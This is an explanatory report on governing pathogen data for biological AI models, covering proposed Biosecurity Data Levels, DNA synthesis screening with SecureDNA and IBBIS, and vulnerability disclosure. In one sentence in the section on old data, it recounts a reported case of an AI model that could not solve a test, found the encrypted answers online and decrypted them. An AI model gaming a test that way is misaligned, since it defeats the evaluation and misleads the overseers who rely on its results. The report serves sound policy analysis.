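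The true share of models with safeguards may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from papers, then checked by hand every surveyed model reported to have a safeguard. These checks should have caught false reports of safeguards, but not safeguards that the language model missed or that developers never documented. Not every model without a safeguard needs one, since the survey includes many narrow tools for tasks such as drug design. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work.

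Epoch AI removed the safeguard information from the published database and offers it to researchers and others with a legitimate interest. Hiding which models lack safeguards protects almost nothing, because about 97% of them do, and a list of those models would be only about 3% shorter than the full database. But Epoch AI also recorded whether each paper acknowledged a potential for misuse. A list of models whose own makers saw that potential would be much more useful to someone looking for a model to misuse. If the withheld information includes it, the restriction makes more sense.

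It is harder to say how much the missing safeguards matter. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found little empirical research on the biosecurity risks of biological AI tools. Peppin et al. (2025) consider the evidence immature and do not think current tools pose an immediate risk. Zimmer's article of August 2026 reports continuing concern that people could use genomic models to design deadly pathogens. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers still lack basic measurements, including of what these models can do and which safeguards would help if the models improve. The with-and-without comparison by ESM3's developers is one such measurement, and other developers could repeat it without publishing a list of what they removed.

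## Biosecurity Data Levels: a proposal to label pathogen data by risk

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 each decided which data was too dangerous to train on, and the data they left out stayed online. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, someone added pathogen data back to Evo 2 within a month of its publication and posted the resulting model on GitHub.

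In February 2026, the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield, the physician Jassi Pannu and their colleagues proposed restricting the most sensitive data before anyone can train AI models on it. Their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) sort pathogen data into five tiers by risk, each with its own access rules. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, outlines the scheme, and a companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues gives more detail.

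### What the tiers measure

Assigning a tier requires judging what an AI system could learn from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues ask how much a dataset would add to a "capability of concern", an ability that could help someone cause a pandemic or a similar outbreak among animals or plants. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) had already proposed several such capabilities in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. These capabilities resemble the outcomes that have worried scientists and officials through decades of debate over risky experiments.

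BDL-0 covers all data that the other tiers do not name, which is the vast majority of biological data, and anyone could use it freely. BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn only general patterns. BDL-2 covers data about properties that matter in animal outbreaks, and BDL-3 covers data about those that matter in human outbreaks. BDL-4 covers data about changes that make a pathogen more dangerous to people than its natural form.

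Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Pannu for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, put the restricted share at an estimated 1% of data, without giving a source. The tier names resemble those of the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical containment. The two systems are otherwise unrelated, so an experiment in a high-containment laboratory does not automatically produce high-tier data.

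Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. The companion paper makes the narrower claim that they endorsed data controls at a 2025 conference, held 50 years after the Asilomar meeting that shaped the first safety rules for genetic engineering. Participants drafted 27 statements, which Rice University had archived by June 2025, about eight months before the tiers appeared in *Science*. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that a statement needed only 30 authors or endorsers to be published.

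The statement on AI proposed tiered access in general terms and warned that tiers alone would not be enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* (Bromberg, Altman and colleagues, 2025) adds in its abstract that many such safeguards have yet to be developed or properly evaluated. The endorsement shows that many specialists favour some control over data, but it is not evidence that they favour these five tiers.

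### The controls attached to each tier

The companion paper assigns user restrictions and technical controls to each tier. A higher tier generally keeps the controls of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who could use the data | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | People with managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
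| BDL-2 | People with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, tracing marks |
| BDL-3 | People with approval for a particular use | A secure research environment, decoys |
| BDL-4 | People who pass screening beforehand | Facial recognition, records of the data's origin |

An access log records who opened or changed the data, and cryptographic signatures make the log hard to alter afterwards. Investigators can use it to trace a leak. Monitoring software would look for warning signs while the data is in use, such as a surge in downloads or a large transfer in the week before someone leaves a job. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good baseline of normal behaviour, and without one the software will raise many false alarms.

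A tracing mark, or watermark, is a hidden identifier in the data that shows where a leaked copy came from. A thief might erase it by editing the data, or add someone else's mark to frame that person. Bloomfield and colleagues say that current marks are hard to preserve through editing and laboratory work, and that a mark must not make the data less accurate.

Decoys are false records that look realistic but contain a subtle biological impossibility. Legitimate work should have no use for them, so anyone who opens one sets off an alarm. A provider that documents its decoys makes them useless, but hiding them risks an honest researcher training a model on false data. The companion paper notes this danger but leaves the design of safe decoys to future work.

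For BDL-3 and BDL-4, the main protection is a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where researchers submit programs to run on the data. The programs run on isolated machines, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, set up in 2020, does this for British health records. Pannu told Labenz that it lets researchers analyze clinical data on 95% of the UK population without seeing the private records.

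Health researchers mostly use such systems for statistics, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the successful examples do not include large-scale AI training. A trained model is also much harder to check than a table of averages, because it may have memorised parts of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous content. Nobody could release such a model with open weights, and outside auditors would have to test it inside the environment.

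### New data and data already in circulation

LAION's safety tags marked links that anyone could follow, whereas a BDL label would come with a restriction on the data it marks. A project's lead researcher would choose the tier before collecting any data, so ideally the restriction would be in place before there was anything to copy. An outsider who learned that a laboratory held BDL-4 data would know it was worth stealing, but could not use the label to download it.

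The same label would work very differently on data that people have already copied around the world. A repository could lock only its own copy, and anyone with another copy could use the label to choose which parts to examine. If the restricted tiers held 1% of an archive, publishing their labels could let people find a part where hazardous items are up to 100 times as concentrated as in the whole archive. If BDL-4 held one item in 100,000 (an invented figure), hazardous items could be up to 100,000 times as concentrated in that tier.

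Much of the older data is already public. Judd (2026) points out in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that the United States regulates who may physically possess its listed pathogens and toxins, but not who may read their genetic sequences, many of which are in public repositories. Bloomfield and colleagues limit their proposed rules to newly created data. They don't cite information hazards as a reason, but these hazards are a good reason not to extend item-level labels to old data.

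Because of this limit, the scheme also would not have stopped the person who added old data back to Evo 2, and it does not directly help developers who want to clean an existing dataset. Pannu told Axios that developers currently have no expert-backed guidance and have to make their "best guess" about what to exclude. Broad definitions of the tiers could give them some guidance without identifying particular items, much as Evo 2's exclusion notice does. If developers needed item-level labels for old data, a repository could share them under managed access.

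Leaving old data unlabeled may not keep it obscure. Labenz expects AI research agents to find and exploit any useful data on the internet. He cites Anthropic's report that its model Opus 4.6, unable to solve a test problem, found the test's encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them. An agent that can do this might also sort a public archive by hazard, which would make the labels easier to replicate. It would still need a criterion for what counts as hazardous, which the tier definitions provide.

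### What the definition of the top tier gives away

Neither the news coverage nor the companion paper discusses whether a public definition of BDL-4 is an attention hazard. In broad terms, the definition probably adds little risk, because the dangerous properties it refers to have been the subject of public policy debates for decades and a malicious reader does not need a tier system to know that they make a pathogen more dangerous.

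The definition adds an expert judgement about which data is most useful for training an AI system on those properties, which someone without specialist knowledge might not reach alone. The restriction protects new data that fits the definition, but some older public data may fit it too, and anyone looking for that data can use the definition as a search guide.

This hazard would grow if the scheme became law. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write clear, objective rules that leave little to local opinion. The board would specify which families of pathogen, kinds of data and quantities belong in each tier. Researchers need that precision to know what the law requires, but it also gives more information to anyone searching for hazardous data.

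Scientists can't comply with secret rules or effectively appeal against them, so the board could publish the general principles and put the finer distinctions in the classification tool that the companion paper suggests giving to researchers. Researchers would describe their planned work and receive a tier for it. Someone could still probe the tool with invented projects, but the board could require users to identify themselves and watch for unusual patterns of questions.

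### The claim about open models

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most sensitive data would make open models easier to defend. If attackers cannot obtain the data they need to retrain a model for a dangerous task, the developer can publish the weights with less risk and may need simpler safeguards. In *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026), co-author Moritz Hanke said that limiting access to sensitive data might be one of the most promising ways to reduce risk when open-weight biological models come from all over the world.

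O'Brien and colleagues made a similar argument about text when they called good data an attacker's bottleneck. The argument is probably stronger for laboratory data, because an attacker can collect and sort public text with a classifier but can replace restricted measurements only by repeating the experiments. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies chapter, says that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

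The need for experiments may become less of an obstacle to replacing a restricted dataset. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that automated machines can do a growing share of the laboratory work needed to produce new data, and that researchers can already pay to use some of them remotely. As that work gets cheaper, restricted datasets become cheaper to replace.

Restricting new data also does not reduce dangers that depend only on old data. The claim holds only if new data makes a large difference beyond what is already available, and Bloomfield and colleagues have not measured that difference.

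Developers would also have to choose between open weights and better performance on some tasks. The National Academies observe that the most competitive AI systems start from huge amounts of general data, and that developers who want to avoid a dangerous ability mostly have to exclude large parts of that data. Narrow tiers could reduce how much data they give up. But a model trained on the restricted data might be better at vaccine research, and its weights could not be open.

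Another approach is to control the models themselves. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiered access to biological AI tools, with user checks that depend on the risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the two proposals as complementary. They conflict for open-weight models, though, because Biosecurity Data Levels give developers a reason to publish the weights, while managed access would keep the riskier tools behind an online service.

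### Outbreaks

Scientists most need open pathogen data when a new disease is spreading. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the scheme to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying the virus, and vaccine developers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early laboratory data could have been classified as BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

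Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem. The companion paper says that policymakers should remove restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, and the *Science* article suggests that expert panels could grant such exceptions. But in January 2020, a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and perhaps before its members had ever met. The post on Covid-19 praises the scheme overall but calls for an exception that does not require a committee's decision. For example, a rule could lift restrictions automatically when a health agency confirms that a new disease is spreading between people.

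A fast exception might still release too little. Pannu told Labenz that vaccine designers knew what to target in 2020 because scientists had spent years studying a related virus from an earlier, smaller outbreak. An exception limited to the new pathogen would leave such background research restricted. That research would also be hard to use in a hurry if few people had worked with it before.

The exception could also release too much, because nobody can recall the data after the emergency ends. Each outbreak would then make some of the most sensitive data public, where the scheme can't govern it. Admitting many more researchers to the secure environment within hours would avoid this, but it would be slower than public release and fewer people could help.

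### Access for poorer countries and small laboratories

The *Science* article, as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), calls for governments to ensure that biosecurity rules do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. The companion paper offers little to achieve this aim, and some of the proposed controls could work against it. For instance, monitoring software might flag a login from an unexpected country, and accreditation is easier for someone at a well-known university.

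Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed the importance of American leadership in *Scaling Laws*, given that most high-tier data comes from the United States, according to the summary of their discussion. The scheme would be easier to start because one country's rules would cover much of the data, but scientists elsewhere would depend on American decisions about access. A laboratory that sent samples abroad and then had to apply for permission to study the results would have less reason to send samples again.

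Bloomfield and colleagues say that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise, risky work could move to the least strict country, and the resulting data could spread from there. Pannu is fairly hopeful that countries can agree. She told Labenz that a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state because the state cannot easily protect its own people from it, so China has as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic.

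Secure research environments are expensive, especially those with enough computing power to train AI models, and small laboratories would find the cost harder to absorb than large ones. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, but laboratories would still pay usage fees toward its operation. Remote access could also help a group that has no powerful computers of its own, if it could afford the fees.

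Academic careers also reward openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a post by an academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that these committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement, and that most would still not give comparable credit for a managed release. A managed release also leaves the laboratory with the long-term cost of running the service. The post makes this point about AI tools, but it applies equally to datasets.

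### Classification and appeal

Under the proposed rules, the lead researcher would choose a tier and submit it to an institutional or regional committee, which would have to respond by a deadline. The Pathogen Data Board would review the more worrying kinds of experiment itself, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. Private companies would have to follow the same rules as scientists with government grants.

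The deadlines and appeals are meant to avoid problems with an existing system. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, uses committees to control access to human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the committees can take months to answer requests, that scientists find some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible.

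They also criticise US rules that depend on whether scientists "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result, because this vague standard is hard to apply consistently. But their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use the same phrase. They regard these definitions as a first draft for the board to make objective. Until it does, two committees could easily put the same dataset in different tiers.

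The direction of errors would probably depend on who chooses the tier. A researcher who wants to publish quickly has a reason to choose a low tier, while a committee that expects blame for a leak, but none for a delayed project, has a reason to choose a high one. An appeal can correct a tier that is too high because the researcher will complain. Nobody has the same incentive to appeal against a tier that is too low, and once the data is public, moving it to a higher tier would mainly draw attention to it.

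### The untested link between data and capability

The scheme assumes that a model gains abilities closely related to the information in its training data, and ranks kinds of data on that basis. The performance losses in ESM3 and Evo 2 support that assumption in general. They don't show that the tiers are in the right order, because neither developer compared the kinds of data that the scheme separates.

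Bloomfield and colleagues call the tiers a set of hypotheses for further testing, and note that several existing models already make useful predictions from lower-tier data alone. If large models can learn the dangerous properties from enough low-tier data, restricting access to the top tiers will protect much less than intended. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports a broader doubt among some experts, who argue that design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data.

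Researchers could test the ranking by training models with and without each kind of data and comparing what the models can do. The full results would show which data contributes most to a dangerous ability, which an attacker would want to know. The researchers could publish which tiers need to change and keep the detailed measurements under managed access, but then outsiders could not fully check the evidence for a rule they must follow.

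### The case for keeping pathogen data open

Restricting pathogen data would do immediate harm, while the benefits depend on an untested assumption about what models learn. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for preventing, detecting and responding to epidemics, and for tracking endemic disease and resistance to antimicrobial drugs. Nobody can know in advance which laboratory will spot an error or find a treatment, and the toxin sequence withheld in 2013 showed how keeping data from most scientists can delay both.

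Defenders of the tiers compare them, imperfectly, to patient privacy rules, which scientists broadly accept. A hospital can remove names from its records and keep most of their scientific value, but the sensitive part of pathogen data is often the part that researchers need. The restrictions would also affect honest researchers more than the most capable attackers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report from August 2026, which finds that access controls might stop individuals with few resources but not states or other well-resourced groups.

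Pannu replies that small groups and lone actors are the main concern, and that even minor barriers would hinder them because the data is now so easy to download anonymously. Managed access can also support a lot of research. Judd points to UK Biobank, which shares health and genetic data from 500,000 people under a single access framework and has led to more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers.

The objection is strongest against BDL-1. The *Science* article describes restricting a "narrow band" of data, but BDL-1 is a broad class that probably includes much routine disease surveillance, so even registration and download limits would affect many users. BDL-4 data would have far fewer legitimate users, who would be easier to identify. A government could restrict the top tiers first and leave BDL-1 open until tests showed that restricting it made a difference.

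### Uptake

By late 2026, there was no public sign that a funder, repository or government had adopted the tiers. Before the scheme appeared in *Science*, Pannu had raised the wider problem in testimony to a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025 (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that if Congress does not act quickly, the NIH or similar agencies abroad could write the first version of the rules.

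American policy has been moving towards combining biological data for use in AI. NSCEB, a commission that Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security, stresses the importance of such data to AI in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*. The commission recommended creating the Web of Biological Data, a single point of access to federally funded datasets. Judd reported in May 2026 that no legislation had implemented this recommendation.

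Judd's proposal would combine such a system with managed access. The Department of Energy would run a pilot, and the government's standards institute would develop common metadata with a field for each dataset's privacy, commercial and biosecurity risks. Croissant has no such field. People could search for sensitive datasets by tier but would still need permission to use them.

Other biosecurity measures are going ahead, apparently without data tiers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* describes a new US policy under which researchers, institutions and agencies assess high-risk experiments before the government funds them. The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will first work on detecting threats and developing vaccines and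 treatments, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

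## DNA synthesis screening: hazard lists shared under controlled access

Biosecurity Data Levels would need a reliable way to give sensitive data only to approved scientists. The US government needed such a system in 2012 to share the details of two influenza papers, but could not set it up in time. Two newer arrangements operate on a small scale. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation in Switzerland, lets DNA synthesis companies check orders against a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the list. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), also a non-profit, controls access to the sensitive data behind a 2025 paper on such checks.

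### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with a known infection have died. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of independent experts, whether the journals should publish the papers. The following sequence comes from the official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

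| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2011 | The NIH announced that the board wanted the papers to give their general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments |
| 20 January 2012 | The researchers suspended this kind of experiment for 60 days |
| 31 January 2012 | Board members wrote in *Science* that their advice had been unanimous and was unprecedented in the life sciences |
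| 16–17 February 2012 | A World Health Organization meeting of 22 participants concluded that withholding the details was not a workable option for these papers |
| 29–30 March 2012 | After reading revised versions, the board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and, by 12 votes to 6, publication of Fouchier's after further changes |
| 20 April 2012 | The NIH director announced that the government agreed and had told the journals |

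Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

In December the government had said it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need. Participants at the February meeting discussed how someone would have to set the criteria for access, run the system, send out the details securely and make sure that recipients kept them confidential. Laboratories that monitor flu viruses had the best claim to the details, because they could look for the same genetic changes in samples from birds and people. But these laboratories were spread around the world under many different laws, and the participants did not think anyone could set up a system for them quickly.

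Withholding the details would also have hidden little from experts. The participants noted that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Like exclusion notices, the shortened papers would have shown every reader that the experiments had succeeded and that the details were dangerous.

The government passed on the board's first recommendation, to cut material from the papers, and the journals held them back. The board changed its advice after seeing revised papers and unpublished data and receiving a classified briefing, and the journals then published the revised papers in full. Later accounts simplify these events. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports that Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, told a workshop that the journals, the researchers and the NIH had not heeded the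 first recommendation.

The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper thought it would still directly help someone misuse the research. They agreed with the majority that the government urgently needed a controlled way to share such findings.

### Why DNA companies need a hazard list

A scientist who needs a particular gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) calls screening these orders a critical control point. A design cannot infect or poison anybody until someone makes it, and many people who could create a dangerous design would need a supplier for the DNA.

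Companies check both who the customer is and what the sequence would do. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which develops common practices for these checks. In the United States, the checks have been based on voluntary guidance. A 2024 government framework would have limited federal research spending to suppliers that screen, but officials were rewriting it in October 2025.

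A company checks a sequence by comparing it with sequences already known to be dangerous. Public lists of dangerous organisms, such as the 15 agents and toxins named in the March 2012 US policy on risky research, are too coarse for this because a dangerous organism shares many genes with harmless relatives. A company that flagged all of those genes would stop much ordinary research, so its list has to identify the stretches of DNA that make the organism dangerous.

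The list's precision makes it sensitive even though, as Judd notes, many of the sequences are public. Someone with a leaked copy could see which sequences are dangerous and what the experts had missed, and then order only what the list does not cover. That would weaken a defence that many companies rely on.

A customer such as a drug company may not want to send an unpublished design to whoever keeps the hazard list. A shared screening system therefore has to keep both the customer's order and the list confidential.

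### Matching an order against a list nobody reads

Ordinary hashes would not protect the list. Most of the dangerous sequences are public, so anyone with a list of their hashes could hash the public sequences and see which ones matched. SecureDNA avoids this by using codes that nobody can compute without a secret key, and it divides the key among several servers. In outline, a check works as follows:

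1. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number, h. It disguises h by raising it to a random power r that only the company knows.
2. The software sends the disguised number to the key servers. Each applies its own part of the secret key k, and the combined result is the disguised number raised to the power k.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a code for the piece.
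4. It sends the code to a database that holds codes of the same kind for the dangerous pieces, and the database reports any match.

The disguise comes off in the third step because the order of the powers doesn't matter:

((hʳ)ᵏ)^(1/r) = hᵏ

The calculation uses arithmetic that makes it impractical to recover h or k from the result. The key servers receive only disguised numbers, and the database receives only codes. A thief who copied the database could not test guesses against it without enough parts of the key.

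A DNA synthesis company still learns from each match that the piece it submitted matches something on the hazard list. Anyone with access could use this to test guesses, so the operator has to know who is sending queries and limit how many they send. After a match, somebody also has to check why the customer wants the sequence, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order it.

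### The data held by IBBIS

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) led to the IBBIS arrangement. The paper reports that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them, and that updates to the software improved detection.

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a fix within two weeks and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Some of the experts it consulted wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while some wanted very little released. In December 2024, the team posted a preprint without much of the detail. When it submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers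 asked for some of the missing detail.

The team restored much of the information in the published version and placed the rest with IBBIS in three tiers, which hold roughly the test data, the same data with the screening results, and the software. To decide what to withhold, the researchers asked how much each piece of information would add to what a malicious person could already do with public tools. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said this comparison let them publish more. She also thought the screening results made the test data considerably more useful to someone planning harm. The results are in effect hazard labels, since they show how each test item fared in screening.

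According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian said the rules should exclude only a few people. Most applicants should qualify if they have a plausible purpose and either belong to a recognisable institution or can explain why they don't. IBBIS sends rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply.

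Microsoft pays for the arrangement through an endowment intended to cover storage and review permanently, but doesn't state the amount. It took the idea from an endowed study of AI at Stanford University that is meant to last as long as the university. If IBBIS can no longer do the work, another trusted organisation is to take over. The rules also allow the release of material that has become less risky.

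IBBIS has answers to most of the questions that the 2012 meeting could not resolve, but its task is easier because the material is a fixed package from one study and no health agency needs it urgently to monitor an outbreak. Confidentiality is still as hard to enforce as it was in 2012. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the workshop that once anybody has access to something, "it's out of your control". A signed agreement gives IBBIS grounds to act against someone who leaks the data, but no way to get the data back.

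In its accounts from October 2025, Microsoft did not say how many people had applied or how many IBBIS had approved, and there seems to be no public count since. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the committee admits most applicants, as Alexanian intended. IBBIS could publish totals by tier, country and type of institution, along with the usual waiting time, without revealing anything about the data.

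### Who can check a secret list

Wittmann and colleagues showed that people can test screening software without publishing the hazard list it uses. They had companies run test sequences through the software and recorded which ones it flagged. The tests revealed a gap, which the companies then closed. But this method finds only the gaps testers think to look for, and it needs the companies' cooperation. A tester who finds a gap also has information that is roughly as sensitive as the list.

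A second list would help estimate how much the first one misses. Suppose one group of experts lists 1,000 dangerous sequences, another lists 800, and 600 appear on both. The first list contains 600 of the second group's 800 sequences, or 75%. If the groups worked independently, the first list probably contains about 75% of all dangerous sequences, which implies a total of about 1,333. Encrypted matching could count the overlap without showing either group the other's list. In practice, both groups would probably read the same literature and overlook some of the same hazards, so true coverage would be lower than the estimate.

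Mistaken entries are easier to notice than missing ones because they hold up harmless orders. A customer can explain the order to the DNA company, but only the list's maintainers can correct the entry. Someone who can read the entry but did not add it should therefore review repeated complaints about it. The maintainers could also publish the number of complaints and corrections so that customers can see whether complaining helps.

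IBBIS needs a similar separation. Alexanian helped write the paper whose data her organisation now guards, and Microsoft led the study and endowed the scheme. Their knowledge of the material is useful for judging requests, but their involvement is awkward if an applicant wants to use the data to show that the paper is wrong. Rejected applicants can write back to IBBIS, though Microsoft mentions no appeal to anyone else in its account. The independent appeals body proposed for Biosecurity Data Levels would suit these cases better.

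A list is easier to keep current when every company queries one database, because a new entry takes effect for all of them at once. Tests of the screening can also go out of date. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, another of the paper's authors, said in October 2025 that the AI tools in the study were already two years old. He wants someone to repeat the study every six months. The maintainers could also publish a checksum of each dated version of the list, so that an approved auditor could later confirm which version a company was using when it accepted an order.

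The IBBIS scheme is clearly better for replication than leaving the data out of the paper, because an approved researcher can rerun the software and check the results. But if that researcher finds a mistake, the confidentiality agreement may prevent them from publishing the evidence. Other scientists would then have to trust the researcher or apply for access themselves. IBBIS could help by letting a second approved researcher confirm the finding and sign a public statement of it.

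### Disagreement over what counts as a hazard

Disagreement about which details were dangerous caused much of the delay in publishing the paper. Diggans told the workshop that reviewers' opinions depended heavily on how much risk each would tolerate. According to the National Academies, the most cautious reviewers had the most influence because the team removed information until every reviewer was satisfied. No one could settle the disagreement by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins and finding out how harmful they were.

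Diggans called for a shared vocabulary and categories of information hazard, so that people "don't talk past each other". He also wants a structured way to justify how a piece of information is categorized. With such categories, a reviewer who wanted to remove a result would have to say what harm it could contribute to and how much it would add to public knowledge. Authors could then answer that specific claim, and *Science* would have a basis for treating later papers consistently.

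Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the workshop that outside reviewers of the company's protein models reached agreement fairly easily when it asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. This suggests that a narrow question helps, though the two cases are not closely comparable. The other reviewers, who found it harder to agree, were judging a description of a weakness in a working defence rather than a model.

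A working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, proposes a two-part, tiered assessment to help scientists, funders and research managers make decisions of this kind. It notes that many institutions have no systematic method for doing so. RAND calls the assessment a living framework, so its categories may change.

Clearer categories could also lead to new metadata that labels data as hazardous. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a public repository of research data, asked the workshop whether metadata could warn readers about data that scientists later decide should not have been public. Such a warning is harmless on a retracted paper with faulty data, but on dangerous data it would create an attention hazard. The repository would do better to restrict its own copy of dangerous data and warn known users privately.

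The categories would also need regular review. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University warned that information that seemed low-risk when scientists released it can become dangerous because of later advances. IBBIS can move its material to a more open tier at any time, but it cannot restrict material that is already public. That favours starting with restricted access when experts are unsure, provided somebody is required to review the decision later.

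### What a large training corpus would require

SecureDNA's method would protect a hazard list much less well if AI developers used it to clean training data. A DNA company submits what its customers order, and presumably very little of that matches the hazard list. A developer would submit its whole corpus, and the replies would give it a complete list of the documents to remove. Limits on the number of queries could not prevent this, because the developer would need an answer about every document.

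The list's owner would have to trust each developer with knowledge of what was removed, or keep both the corpus and the training inside a secure system. Publishing a cleaned corpus would also reveal what was removed, unless the owner removed harmless entries as well, as LAION did.

Text also needs a different kind of matching, because the same instructions can be worded in many ways and an exact code would match only passages copied word for word. Somebody would have to run a classifier like the one in Deep Ignorance. If the corpus is public, the list's owner could run the classifier on its own computers, and the developer would never need a copy.

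Human reviewers would have to rely on samples because EleutherAI's strong filter removed about 34.5 million documents. By comparison, IBBIS controls access to data from a study with roughly 70,000 redesigned proteins. If reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 removed documents, they could estimate the share that was irrelevant to within about three percentage points. At ten seconds a document, this would take less than three hours, and they could publish the result without identifying any of the documents.

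Finding out what the filter missed would be much harder. Suppose the reviewers read 3,000 random documents from the 375 million that EleutherAI's filter kept and find nothing hazardous. They could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is hazardous, but there could still be as many as 375,000 hazardous documents. They would learn more by running a second, independently built filter and reading a sample of the documents the two filters disagree on.

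Individual appeals would hardly work at this scale, because most writers would never learn that a filter had removed their pages. People could instead challenge how the filter treats a subject. Vaccine researchers, for example, could ask how often it removes papers on vaccine safety, and the owner could give the rate and let approved reviewers check it. The same process could test for bias against particular groups, which auditors have found in other filters.

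Somebody would have to pay for all this again whenever the filter changed, because each version would remove a different set of documents. Microsoft's endowment covers the data from only one study. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, told the workshop that academic researchers and small companies cannot afford to run managed access on their own, and that governments should help fund it.

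## Software vulnerability databases: what publishing weaknesses did to attacks

Researchers have hardly measured how often people misuse hazard labels on training data. Attacks on software are easier to count because they arrive over a network and leave traces. Security specialists have also published records of software weaknesses for decades, many with severity scores, so researchers have studied what attackers did when a record appeared.

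### Vulnerability records and coordinated disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, such as by stealing data or taking over a computer. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly reported flaw an identifier. The US government's National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score and details such as whether an attacker has to log in and how complicated the attack is. Each record is in effect a risk tag on a piece of software. Administrators use these tags to decide which flaws to repair first, but attackers can also use them to choose which to try. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) counts 48,244 CVE records published in 2025, 20% more than in 2024.

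Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the maker prepares a fix, or patch, before anyone publishes the details. Finders often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maker can't delay indefinitely. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details immediately. Its supporters say that users can then take precautions and that publicity forces makers to act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* provides some evidence for the second claim, reporting that makers release patches sooner after a disclosure.

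### How attackers responded to publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, began with a simple model of an attacker's decision. The attacker pays C₀ once for working attack code, then launches up to κ attacks that cost c each and gains ρ from each success. If a share n of computers have the flaw, and the owners of a share θ of those have installed the patch, a random attack succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). Attacking is worthwhile if

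κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c) > C₀

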